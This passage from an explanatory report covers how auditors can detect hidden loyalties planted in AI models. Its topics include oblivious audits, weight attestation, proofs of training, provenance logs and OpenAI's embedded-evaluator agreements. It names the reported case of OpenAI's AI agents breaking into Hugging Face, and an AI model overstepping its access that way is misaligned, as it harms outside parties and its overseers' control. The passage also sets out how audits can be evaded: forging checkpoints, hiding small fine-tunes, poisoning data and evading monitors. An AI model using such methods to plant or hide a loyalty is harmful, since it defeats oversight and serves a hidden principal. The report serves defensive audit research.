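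Another defence is to hide which answers the auditor will read. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, note that a company audited on 400 people, half from each of two groups, can hide a one-point gap between the groups by changing two answers. In their protocol, the company must answer 2,000 questions and commit to the answers. The auditor then uses a cryptographic method, private information retrieval, to read 400 of them without revealing which ones.

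Because the company doesn't know which 400 the auditor will read, it has to alter many more answers to be safe. By the team's formula, changing 220 of the 2,000 is enough to pass with 95% probability. The auditor also has a few canaries, questions whose true answers are already known from elsewhere, for instance from the public service. If $k$ canaries each have a chance $q$ of going unrecognised, and the company alters a share $a$ of the answers, the auditor catches it with probability

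$$1 - (1 - qa)^k.$$

With five canaries and $q = 0.8$, the probability is 2% when the company changes two of 400 answers and 37% when it changes 220 of 2,000.

That comparison makes the protocol look slightly better than it is, because the formula gives a number of changes that is enough for a cautious company. A company willing to fail half the time could change about ten answers in 2,000, the same share as before. A developer with a loyal model could more simply use a clean model to answer all 2,000 questions. Hiding the choice of questions doesn't help against this, but the canaries might if they include questions on which the public service has already shown its loyalty.

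A more basic limit is that questions can't distinguish between models that answer them identically. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) considers all the models that would have given the same answers as the one the auditor questioned. An audit is manipulation-proof if the quantity the auditor cares about hardly varies among these models, because the company then can't gain much by switching from one to another. For a large language model, they include one that gives the same answer to every audit question but serves a senator whenever it sees a password.

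### Why outsiders can't always sample

A thorough loyalty audit may need automated queries, multiple accounts and attempts to bring out harmful behaviour, any of which the terms of service can forbid. A developer's abuse filters may also ban an account if the auditor keeps posing as a violent extremist. The remaining accounts will tend to be those used for mild questions, so the auditor should record which questions came before each ban.

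Personalisation can lead to different responses for honest accounts, because a service may adjust to a user's location, language and earlier conversations. The auditor can open pairs of accounts that differ in only one respect, such as a stated employer. Updates cause a similar problem if they change the model between samples. Facebook, for example, changed its algorithm without notice during a study of the platform and political polarisation in 2020. An auditor should therefore query the endpoint and the ordinary accounts at the same time.

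*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed a safe harbour to deal with the first two obstacles. Developers would promise not to sue researchers who study their models in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find, and not to suspend those researchers' accounts. The second promise could undermine a loyalty audit if researchers had to register with the developer first, because the developer would then know which accounts to treat with care. An independent body could hold the list of names instead, and confirm that an account belongs to a researcher only after the developer has banned it.

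A safe harbour doesn't help with military or classified services, which an outsider can't use. Staff with security clearance could run the auditor's questions there and report only whether the answers matched. They may also be able to check the model file if it is on the government's own machines.

### Proving which weights are running

Statistical tests give the auditor only a probability that two services use the same model. Cryptography and special hardware can provide firmer evidence and make it harder to swap the model after the audit.

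| Method | What it shows | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | A file is identical to the one the auditor examined | Very low | Whether any service uses that file |
| Attestation | A particular machine loaded certain software and weights | Low in early tests, but needs suitable chips | Whether the chip is secure, and whether a request went to that machine |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Weights matching the commitment produced a particular answer | Very high for large models | Answers that come without a proof |

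The commitment here is the fingerprint of the weights that an auditor keeps after white-box access. It would work even for a model on a classified network, where an official could check the file and report only "match" or "no match". But if the developer compresses the model for customers after the audit, the check will fail even though nobody has done anything wrong, so the auditor should fingerprint the version that customers will get.

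With attestation, a secure enclave signs a statement about the software and weights it has loaded. The customer's computer can check the signature and compare the fingerprint in the statement with the one from the auditor. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one Nvidia chip. The first token of an answer took 9% to 16% longer to arrive. Total output fell by 15% when the machine handled one request at a time and by 3% when it handled 64.

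Unlike random sampling, attestation could protect the officials most likely to be targeted, because each official's own software can refuse to connect to a machine that doesn't show the right fingerprint. This works only if the protected software handles the whole conversation. An ordinary server that passes messages between the customer and the protected machine could add an instruction to favour a senator or send some questions elsewhere. The attestation should therefore also cover the system prompt, any adapters and the code that runs the model. Cai and colleagues add that outsiders need to be able to inspect the software, since they can learn very little from a fingerprint of secret code.

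Unlike attestation, a zero-knowledge proof doesn't require trust in the chip maker. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights, then supplies a proof that those weights produced a given answer. The customer can check the proof without learning the weights. Creating the proof takes a lot of computing, though. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image classifier. At that speed, proving a 500-token answer from a language model would take two weeks, even if each token took no more work than the classifier's prediction. Researchers have since built proof systems for language models, but Cai and colleagues still described the overhead as substantial in 2025.

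An auditor could avoid most of this work with spot checks. The developer would commit to every answer when it sends it, and the auditor would later choose 50 at random for the developer to prove. If another model wrote 10% of the answers, the auditor would have a 99.5% chance of choosing at least one of them, and the developer couldn't produce a valid proof for it. If another model wrote only 0.1%, the chance would be about 5%. Here too, answers to officials need their own sample.

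All three methods check whether the model being served is the one the auditors examined. They could have caught a switch like Meta's with Llama 4, but they can't show whether the weights contain a hidden loyalty. If an insider plants a loyalty before the audit and the auditors miss it, the fingerprint will match, the chip will sign a correct statement and every proof will be valid. Customers will then have good evidence that they are using the audited model, even though it serves the insider's principal.

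## Reconstructing a model's training history

A matching fingerprint links the model that customers use to the file the auditors examined, but not to the training that produced it. If somebody planted a loyalty in March and the auditors arrived in June, the best evidence may be in the company's records of what it trained in March, on what data and at whose request. With a full history, an auditor can search the training data knowing that none is missing, and look for undeclared training steps.

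### The record as a graph

The ideal record is a graph that links every dataset, code version, training run and checkpoint to the things it came from, called its parents. If the developer merges checkpoints by combining their weights, the result has several parents. The table gives a simplified history of an invented model.

| Item | Parents |
|---|---|
| Dataset 1, filtered web text | Raw web text, filter code version 12 |
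| Checkpoint A, after pretraining | Random starting weights, dataset 1, training code version 30, run 101 |
| Dataset 2, example conversations | The older model that wrote them, contractors' edits |
| Checkpoint B, after fine-tuning | Checkpoint A, dataset 2, training code version 31, run 214 |
| Checkpoint C, after reinforcement learning | Checkpoint B, a set of tasks, scoring code version 8, run 230 |
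| Checkpoint D, a merge | Checkpoints B and C |
| Production model | Checkpoint D, compression code version 3 |

The auditor starts at the production model and works backwards until every branch ends in raw data or random starting weights. Some missing links are obvious, such as a checkpoint with no parents or a deleted dataset. Others appear only when the auditor repeats a step. Compression can be set up to give the same result every time, so the auditor can compress checkpoint D and compare the result's fingerprint with the production model's. If they differ, the record of the compression is wrong or somebody changed the weights in a step that isn't in the graph.

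*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) recommends using fingerprints to check the repeatable steps, such as preparing data and compressing weights, and reserving more elaborate methods for training itself.

A missing link in a model's reported ancestry is a reason to ask questions, but it may have an innocent explanation. According to *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026), reported and true ancestry can differ because somebody left out an entry, made a mistake or uploaded a copy of someone else's model.

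The developer can make the graph harder to alter by including the parents in each item's fingerprint. If $H$ is the function that computes fingerprints and item $v$ has parents $p_1, \dots, p_k$, then

$$f(v) = H\big(\text{contents of } v,\ f(p_1), \dots, f(p_k)\big).$$

If someone later deletes a suspicious conversation from dataset 2, the fingerprints of dataset 2, checkpoints B, C and D, and the production model all change. An auditor who already has the production model's old fingerprint will see that something in its history has changed.

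How much detail to keep depends partly on storage. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a full record might include the weights before and after every training step, along with the gradients, settings, random seeds and data used, but warn of major storage bottlenecks. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, saving only the weights at each of 100,000 steps would take 200 petabytes. Saving them every 1,000 steps would take 200 terabytes. A large company could manage that, but the auditor would then have to find out what happened between saves.

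### What ordinary company records add

Companies also keep records for billing, debugging and security, and these can fill gaps in the graph or expose a false entry.

| Record | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Code history | Who changed the training or scoring code, and when | Code that somebody ran without saving it to the shared history |
| Scheduler logs, from the software that assigns jobs to chips | Which account ran a job, on which chips and for how long | The real purpose of a job with a vague or false name |
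| Storage logs | Which account read a checkpoint or dataset, and what it wrote afterwards | Work on copies outside the company's storage system |
| Chip-hour accounts | Whether the declared jobs add up to the computing time the company used | Small jobs |

Suppose an engineer secretly fine-tunes checkpoint D and leaves the run out of the graph. The scheduler log has a one-hour job on eight chips. The storage log shows that the same account read checkpoint D just before the job and wrote a file of the same size just after it. The code history has no matching script. The run could have been an ordinary experiment, so these records don't prove that the engineer planted a loyalty, but the auditor can now ask for the file.

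The engineer could delete one of these entries more easily than all of them, especially if different people run the systems. The auditor should therefore get each log from whoever maintains it, instead of asking one manager for a summary.

### Proof-of-learning and how to forge it

Logs can show that a company ran a training job, but not that the job produced the checkpoint the company says it did. An auditor can check this by repeating some of the training.

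In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to verify a record of a model's training. They designed it to help the owner of a stolen model prove that they had trained it, rather than to audit it for hidden loyalties. During training, the owner saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the settings, the order of the data and fingerprints of the data. A verifier later loads one saved checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next one and measures the distance between the result and that next checkpoint. If the distance is below a set tolerance, that part of the record passes.

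The verifier doesn't have to repeat all of the training. Jia and colleagues suggested checking only the few largest changes to the weights in each pass through the data, because they expected forgeries to contain unusually large ones. The verifier also checks the start of the record. If training began from random weights, a statistical test can check whether they look random. If it began from an existing model, that model needs its own proof, and so on back to the first model.

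Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), several of whom had worked on the original proposal, showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that a forger can exploit both the tolerance and the choice of what to check. Their simplest attack involves no training. The forger picks random starting weights and saves evenly spaced points on a straight line from there to the finished model as fake checkpoints. The forger then claims to have trained with a learning rate close to zero, so that each step barely changes the weights.

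Suppose the tolerance is 1% of the distance from start to finish, and the forger saves 200 fake checkpoints, each 0.5% further along. When the verifier repeats the training between two of them, the weights hardly move, so the result is about 0.5% away from the next checkpoint, which is within the tolerance. In the experiments, this attack passed even when the verifier checked every step.

A second attack exploits the rule about large changes. The forger does a little genuine training with big steps, which the verifier will select for checking, and fakes the rest. Fang and colleagues found that the attack always worked if the forger knew how many changes the verifier would check.

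They could block the known attacks by making the tolerance depend on the size of each change, but they could not prove that this would stop new ones. They concluded that such a proof would need a better theory of how deep learning works.

A developer hiding a loyalty is also better placed to forge a training record than the thief these methods were meant to stop. Because the developer did train the model, it can supply a genuine record of almost all of the training and only has to falsify the short period when somebody planted the loyalty.

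### Proof-of-training-data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a four-step method that is closer to what a loyalty auditor needs. It tests whether a developer has truthfully reported the data used to train a model, and is meant to catch false reports however much computing power the developer has.

1. **Commit.** Before training, the developer fingerprints every piece of data and combines the fingerprints into a random seed. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data.
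2. **Deposit checkpoints.** The developer saves the weights at regular intervals and later gives them to the auditor with the data and code.
3. **Re-run chosen segments.** The auditor picks some of the stretches between checkpoints and repeats the training.
4. **Compare.** The auditor checks whether the results are close enough to the saved checkpoints.

The seed makes it hard for a developer to invent a different training history afterwards. Removing one conversation from the dataset changes the seed, which reorders all the data, so the saved checkpoints would no longer match the new order.

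It also limits tampering with random numbers, a method Goldwasser and colleagues used for one of their undetectable backdoors. The developer contributes only a 32-bit number to the seed. It can try other numbers or make small changes to the data before training, but it can't choose the starting weights directly.

For the comparison, let $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ be two consecutive checkpoints and $\hat{W}_i$ the weights the auditor gets by repeating the training between them. The error is

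$$\frac{\|\hat{W}_i - W_i\|}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|\hat{W}_i - W_{i-1}\| + \|W_i - W_{i-1}\|\right)}.$$

Dividing by the distance the weights moved defeats the straight-line forgery. With a learning rate near zero, $\hat{W}_i$ is almost the same as $W_{i-1}$, so the error is about 2, its maximum.

Re-running training takes a lot of computing, so Choi and colleagues added a less demanding test for the whole record. A model fits its most recent training data slightly better than other text, and this advantage fades as training continues. If the developer says the model saw a batch of documents just before checkpoint 9, its advantage on those documents should peak at checkpoint 9. The auditor can test this on 1% of the data, using a total of about 1.3% of the computing used in training. In experiments with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the test caught made-up checkpoints and records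 that joined the start of one training run to the end of another.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) extends the approach to treaties between states and adds other easy checks, such as whether the model's performance improves along the curve researchers expect from a run of that size.

The memory test can't find the data that matters most in a loyalty audit, because the auditor can't test for documents the developer never declared. Re-running a segment of training does expose undeclared data, since the auditor's copy won't have learned from it, but only if the auditor picks the right segment. If a run has 1,000 segments and the poisoned data is in one of them, re-running 20 at random gives a 2% chance of including that segment.

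Auditors can sometimes find signs of undisclosed training data in a model's weights. Choi and colleagues secretly added computer code to one training segment, equal to 5% of its size, and the weights moved noticeably further there than in neighbouring segments. Each segment had about 490 million tokens, so the added code was roughly 25 million. A loyalty like the one Lamerton and Roger planted with 60,000 conversations would need about 60 million tokens if each conversation had 1,000, which might have been detectable in a run of this size. The 250 poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues had fewer than 300,000 tokens, or 0.06% of a segment, and probably would not have been detectable.

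Larger runs make this harder. If a run has 100 trillion tokens and 1,000 checkpoints, each segment has 100 billion tokens, and even the 60,000 conversations would be only 0.06% of a segment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors, small additions of data or small direct edits to the weights.

An auditor can avoid part of this problem by checking each stage of training separately. Fine-tuning takes so much less compute than pretraining that the auditor may be able to repeat all of it. Reinforcement learning is harder to check because the model generates its own training material during training, so the developer can't fingerprint that material in advance. An auditor could still save the model's answers and scores and check that the updates follow from them, but would lose the protection of the seed.

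The auditor also needs the developer's data, code and weights, as well as hardware that can repeat the training. Choi and colleagues suggest doing this on a sealed computer cluster that both sides trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement between countries.

If somebody put the loyal conversations into the declared dataset, every check will pass. The auditor then knows that the conversations are in the data but still has to find them.

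### Why an honest re-run gives different weights

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010. AI chips do many additions at once, and the order can vary with the hardware, software and timing.

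Each difference is tiny, but every training step builds on the one before. Jia and colleagues measured the effect on a small image classifier. When they repeated training one step at a time, the error was about 0.1% of the distance between two independently trained models. When they repeated the whole run from the same starting weights with the same data in the same order, the error was about 96%, so the honest copy ended up almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would be. Software settings meant to remove the randomness reduced the full-run error to 57%.

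*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* says that a mismatched fingerprint after retraining "proves nothing". Auditors therefore re-run short segments of training and tolerate small differences in the results, but a careful attacker can try to keep a change to the weights within that tolerance.

Recent work tries to remove the need for a tolerance. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model whose developers fixed the order of every calculation, including those that combine results from different chips. The developers also released the data, the code and every intermediate checkpoint, so anyone can repeat any single step on one ordinary machine and get exactly the same bits. In a run like this, a single wrong bit shows that the declared step didn't produce that checkpoint, so an attacker can't pass off even a very small edit to the weights as noise.

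But the developer has to plan for this before training starts. "1B" stands for a billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of the largest models. *OVIG* (2026) describes exact replay as difficult in training systems that companies have tuned for speed. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the rounding behaviour of AI chips on an ordinary processor, which could help an auditor who doesn't have the developer's hardware.

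Cryptography could in principle replace re-running the training. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit in which the developer commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can then request calculations on the hidden data, such as how many examples mention a certain senator, and get provably correct answers without seeing any of the examples. According to the survey, proving training is substantially harder than proving that a model produced a particular answer. *OVIG* reports that proofs of training are still impractical for routine use on large models.

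### Working out the parents from the finished model

An auditor who doubts the graph can also look for signs of ancestry in the model itself. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) tests whether two models share an ancestor by comparing their weights. In the paper's benchmarks, the test perfectly separated fine-tuned, compressed and pruned models (pruning deletes some of the weights) from models with independent origins. It also correctly identified which three of ten public models were related to Llama 2.

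An auditor can know that two models are related without knowing which came first. *Witness Overlap* (2026) addresses this with a third model from the same family. Suppose a parent $P$ has two children, with weights $P + a$ and $P + b$. Separate fine-tuning runs usually change the weights in nearly unrelated directions, so the paths from the parent to the two children are almost at right angles. From the first child, the path to the parent is $-a$ and the path to the sibling is $b - a$. Both paths undo $a$, so they point in similar directions. If $a$ and $b$ are equally long and exactly at right angles, the angle between the two paths from the first child is 45 degrees.

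This might expose a forged checkpoint. If an insider fine-tunes the finished model and passes the result off as an earlier version, auditors could tell from the angles that it was derived from the finished model.

The lineage-tree method uses the training data instead. Fine-tuning a model raises the probability it assigns to the fine-tuning data, and its descendants should inherit some of that increase. If a model has inherited the increase for one fine-tuning dataset but not for another, the auditor can work out which branch the model came from.

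Auditors who can't see the weights can compare the models' answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) checks whether two models give matching outputs more often than unrelated models do. *TokenPrint* (2026) builds a fingerprint from 250 runs of each model and works even when the two models share no weights. This could matter if a model with a hidden loyalty wrote the training examples for its successor. Thakur and Khoury's test would miss that connection because it treats a model trained on another's outputs as unrelated.

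But these methods identify related models, and a secretly fine-tuned copy is related to the same models as a version without the secret fine-tuning. The methods can contradict a false claim about where a model came from, but they can't confirm that the list of training steps is complete.

### How much computing power a loyalty takes

A common estimate is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Fine-tuning a model with 32 billion parameters, the largest size Lamerton and Roger used, on 60 million tokens therefore takes about

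$$6 \times (32 \times 10^9) \times (60 \times 10^6) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{19}$$

operations. A frontier training run might take $5 \times 10^{26}$. The fine-tuning is about one part in 43 million of that, well under a ten-millionth.

If one chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, the fine-tuning takes about eight chip-hours and the frontier run about 350 million. Even if the company could account for 99.9% of its chip-hours, the rest would be enough for more than 40,000 fine-tuning jobs of this size. Fine-tuning a model with a trillion parameters would take about 250 chip-hours, still less than a millionth of the frontier run. Monitoring AI development through total computing power, as some have proposed, may be useful for other purposes, but it can't reveal a secret loyalty.

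An auditor might find a tiny training job in job-level records, because even a small one has an entry in the scheduler log and has to read a checkpoint from somewhere. The auditor only needs to list the jobs that read an ancestor of the production model and find out what happened to the files they wrote, not explain every small job at a company that could run thousands of them.

The scheduler will have no record of the fine-tuning if the attacker copies the weights to a machine outside the company's systems and trains them there. But the attacker still has to copy the weights out and bring the altered version back, and the storage and release logs should record both steps unless somebody has tampered with the logs.

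### Plans A, B and C

Of the three plans in Tom Davidson's note for Forethought, only Plan A includes a tamper-proof record of all the training data. Plan B prevents swaps and audits the model but keeps no such record, and Plan C has only the audit. Davidson guessed that the leading companies were at Plan C and cited no survey of their practices.

He thinks companies will more likely than not have reached Plan A by the time data poisoning could be catastrophic, because AI systems will be good enough to help build the tracking. But if superhuman AI arrives within a few years, he thinks companies are more likely to be at Plan B, which he considers inadequate in the long run. He would therefore put about 55% of additional research effort into Plan B and 40% into Plan A.

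Capable AI may not make Plan A likely. A company still has to want the tracking, and an executive who planned to plant a hidden loyalty would have a reason to delay the tracking. The AI systems that build it could also have hidden loyalties, if somebody tampered with them first.

Davidson describes an attack that could still work under Plan A. An insider fine-tunes a copy of a half-trained model to be loyal, works out how its weights differ from the original's, and searches for harmless-looking data that would push the original the same way. The tracking system would record that data, but nobody reading it would see anything wrong. Committing to the data and its order before training starts should make this much harder, because the insider wouldn't know what the weights will be when the model reaches each example. Developers who add data partway through lose some of that protection, and Davidson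 suggests treating data created during training with extra caution.

### Who can edit the logs

All of this depends on records that the developer keeps. The easiest improvement is to make changes visible. In a chained log, each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before:

$$e_t = H(e_{t-1},\ \text{entry}_t).$$

If somebody changes an entry in the training log, every later fingerprint in the chain changes too. But a person who controls the whole log can recalculate those fingerprints so that the chain looks intact.

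To stop this inside a company, Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping logs and datasets on storage that lets people add files but not change them, holding copies in different places, and fingerprinting them again at regular intervals. They also recommend requiring more than one person to approve changes to a dataset or the release of a model. They acknowledge that many such measures slow people down.

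Separation of duties means giving these powers to different people. An engineer who can start training runs shouldn't be able to edit the scheduler log, and the administrator of that log shouldn't be able to release models. A lone insider then needs an accomplice or a stolen password. Separation does little against a chief executive, who can give orders to both.

*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that automates some of this. Engineers submit training jobs to the platform, which fingerprints the data and results and signs a record that outsiders can check. The prototype handles small models for images and tables of data, not language models. An auditor would also want to know who runs the platform, since anyone with access to its signing key can sign a false record.

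Keeping fingerprints of the log outside the company is the better protection against executives. Each evening the company could send the latest fingerprint to a regulator, an auditor or a public register. Each one is 32 bytes, so a year of them takes up less than 12 kilobytes, and they don't reveal the log's contents. If the company later rewrites its March entries, the chain will no longer match the fingerprints it sent in March. A missing day would be visible too. If several custodians held copies, the company couldn't hide a rewrite or a missing day by pressuring one of them.

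Depositing a record with a custodian shows only that the record hasn't changed since then. An insider can still deposit a false record, but has to make it consistent with the code history and the scheduler and storage logs before knowing which training segments an auditor will re-run. This is much harder than altering the files after an auditor requests them.

Executives could also leave a group of chips out of the logging system. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests having individual chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights in their memory, ideally signed by the chip. An auditor who found a fingerprint that matched no checkpoint in the graph would know that the company had trained or run something it hadn't declared. The paper rates this as moderately feasible, within one to five years. It would work only if the auditor knew about all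 the company's chips.

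## Embedded evaluators and the terms developers set

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer for an extended period. Someone who works in a company's offices for months is more likely than a visitor to hear about problems such as a group of chips missing from the logs. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to take embedded evaluators from four organisations. OpenAI wrote or approved most of the rules they work under, including the rules on whom they may talk to.

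### From two pledges to signed agreements

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, committed the company to embedded evaluators in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to do the same. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, describes Anthropic's pledge as employee-level access. Altman used the phrase "employee-like access", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

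Taken literally, employee-level access means that an assessor can use the same models, code, documents and internal chat as an employee doing similar research, and can talk to colleagues without asking first. The term is still ambiguous, because employees of one company have very different permissions. If only one small team can read the code that scores a model's answers, a developer could withhold that code and still truthfully say that assessors have the access of a typical employee.

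Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, argued for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders had usually tested a model's final checkpoint shortly before release. Apollo argued that this could not have caught problems like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, and many depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. Models may also notice that they are being tested. The same concerns apply to hidden loyalties.

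By then OpenAI had published its own view of what outside assessors should do. On 22 September it listed four areas and seven principles for them, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. The principles include giving the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

A week later OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company breaks no law by limiting its auditor's access.

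Anthropic signed with Faculty, an AI company owned by the consultancy Accenture. On 16 November, OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise of 12 September, and worries that the company is retreating from it.

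### What the assessors get

Apollo is looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers' intentions. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will judge how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are. The table compares these three arrangements.

| | Apollo | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and checkpoints | Selected public and unreleased models, and training checkpoints | Checkpoints from the one run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only |
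| Training data | Relevant datasets, and reinforcement-learning records with rewards and available reasoning | Samples of what the model wrote in training and tests | Many transcripts from earlier training and test runs |
| Code | Relevant code | Depends on "agreed access" | Not in its list of terms, but it may run some of its own tools |
| Interviewees | Staff OpenAI has approved, though Apollo can suggest names | Depends on "agreed access" | Researchers OpenAI has approved |
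| Duration | Four months, with six people | A first phase, with a second assessment under discussion | Six weeks, with a follow-up of about eight weeks planned for early 2027 |
| Funding | OpenAI supplies tools and computing | OpenAI supplies agreed resources | No payment, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and desks |
| Publication | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information | Findings from the run | One report, with possible redactions and nothing about internal-only models |

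Apollo's announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), describes its terms, as do passages that Mowshowitz quotes and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Transluce describes its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Goodfire, which develops tools for reading a model's internal workings, has a role closer to a consultant's. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own staff, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but readers of its findings should know about the offer.

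These arrangements provide much more time than outsiders had after the Hugging Face attack. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit had six days on site to investigate it, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI. That is at most 18 working days between them, compared with about 500 for six people from Apollo over four months.

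Even 500 days may not be enough to read everything. The Hugging Face team had so much material that it gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One member, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident". An auditor searching for hidden loyalties would have another reason to be careful, because agents that run on the developer's own models may have the same loyalty the auditor is looking for.

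### Apollo's rules

OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk, or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold information merely because it makes the company look bad. UA.News adds that the agreement limits access to particular claims, models and periods.

If an assessor asks for the code that scores political briefings, OpenAI might say it's a trade secret. That could well be true, since scoring code is valuable, even if the code contains a bonus for flattering the chief executive. The ban on withholding evidence because it is unfavourable doesn't help much here, because a file can be both secret and damning, and OpenAI decides whether to withhold it.

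Apollo's assessors can discuss confidential matters only with employees OpenAI has cleared. They must keep a record of formal conversations, and they work on OpenAI's computers, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). If an employee who hasn't been cleared approaches an assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, as Boise State Public Radio reports in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told NPR, the US public radio network, that assessors can ask to talk to employees who haven't been cleared yet.

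Apollo can't publish information from its conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. The agreement's term for this confirmation is "attestation", which here means a statement by the company, not a signature from a chip. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

If an engineer on the approved list told Apollo that somebody had changed the scoring code to give a bonus to briefings that praise the chief executive, Apollo would have a few options.

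1. It can ask OpenAI to confirm the statement. Somebody at the company then learns what the engineer said, and may be able to work out who said it.
2. It can look for the bonus itself in the code or the rewards. If it finds one, the finding no longer depends on the engineer's word, though OpenAI can still ask to redact the evidence.
3. It can report that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement. If the content stays confidential, readers learn that a gap exists but not what is in it.

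The second is by far the best, but it is possible only if the agreed scope includes the code or the rewards. If the engineer isn't on the list, the conversation may never get that far, because few people would report their chief executive through a process that starts by informing the company.

The rule has a sensible purpose. Employees misremember things and repeat rumours, and a company can reasonably object to seeing a casual guess in a published report. But requiring assessors to corroborate what employees tell them, without giving the company a say, would address that problem equally well.

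Apollo strongly values what it calls meta-transparency, the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may ask for redactions, including of evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how each redaction affects what readers can judge. These terms are an improvement on those METR had in June 2026, when it needed OpenAI's approval for its whole post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

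Transluce has negotiated similar terms. It keeps editorial control of its report and will list what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If other assessors do the same, outsiders will eventually be able to tell how often developers refuse each kind of request and when a refusal is unusual.

### METR's proposal and the dispute over scope

In October METR had proposed a broader assessment, which would try to establish the worst that a developer's AI agents might plausibly do. Independent researchers would ideally have access to code and infrastructure, including training code and the company's simulation tools, "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", as quoted by Mother Jones. This standard is more useful than "employee-like" because it ties the assessor's access to the question under study. METR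 also asked to analyse internal incidents and gave the Hugging Face attack as an example.

The agreement METR got in November is narrower. It covers one training run, although METR can set its own priorities and choose its own experiments within that run. In a footnote, OpenAI called the scope "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. A second assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, still depended on agreement about its scope.

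| | METR's October proposal | METR's first phase at OpenAI | Apollo's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Misalignment across the developer's AI agents | The largest reinforcement-learning run | Four claims about models that subvert controls |
| Access to code | What an employee studying similar questions would have | Depends on agreement | Relevant code, unless OpenAI withholds it |
| Past incidents | Included | Monitoring records for the one run | Flagged behaviour and internal use, within agreed periods |

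Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing publicly about the scope of the assignment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote in early December that OpenAI was treating it as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. According to Infobae, Chen said the assessors had access to OpenAI's largest training run to date, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed that somebody had tried to influence the decision during the talks.

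Neither man named a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell exactly what the limit on access is. Their accounts may be compatible, since OpenAI's largest run is still only one part of one model's training. Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, concluded in a memo that Apollo had too little access to check what it is supposed to check. Nightingale expects Apollo to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

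If Nightingale is correct, Apollo's right to disclose the limits of its evaluation will matter more than any of its technical access. For a ministry deciding whether to buy the model, a report stating "we could not tell, because OpenAI did not provide the following" is much more useful than a clean result from an assessor who didn't mention what was missing.

### The dismissed researchers

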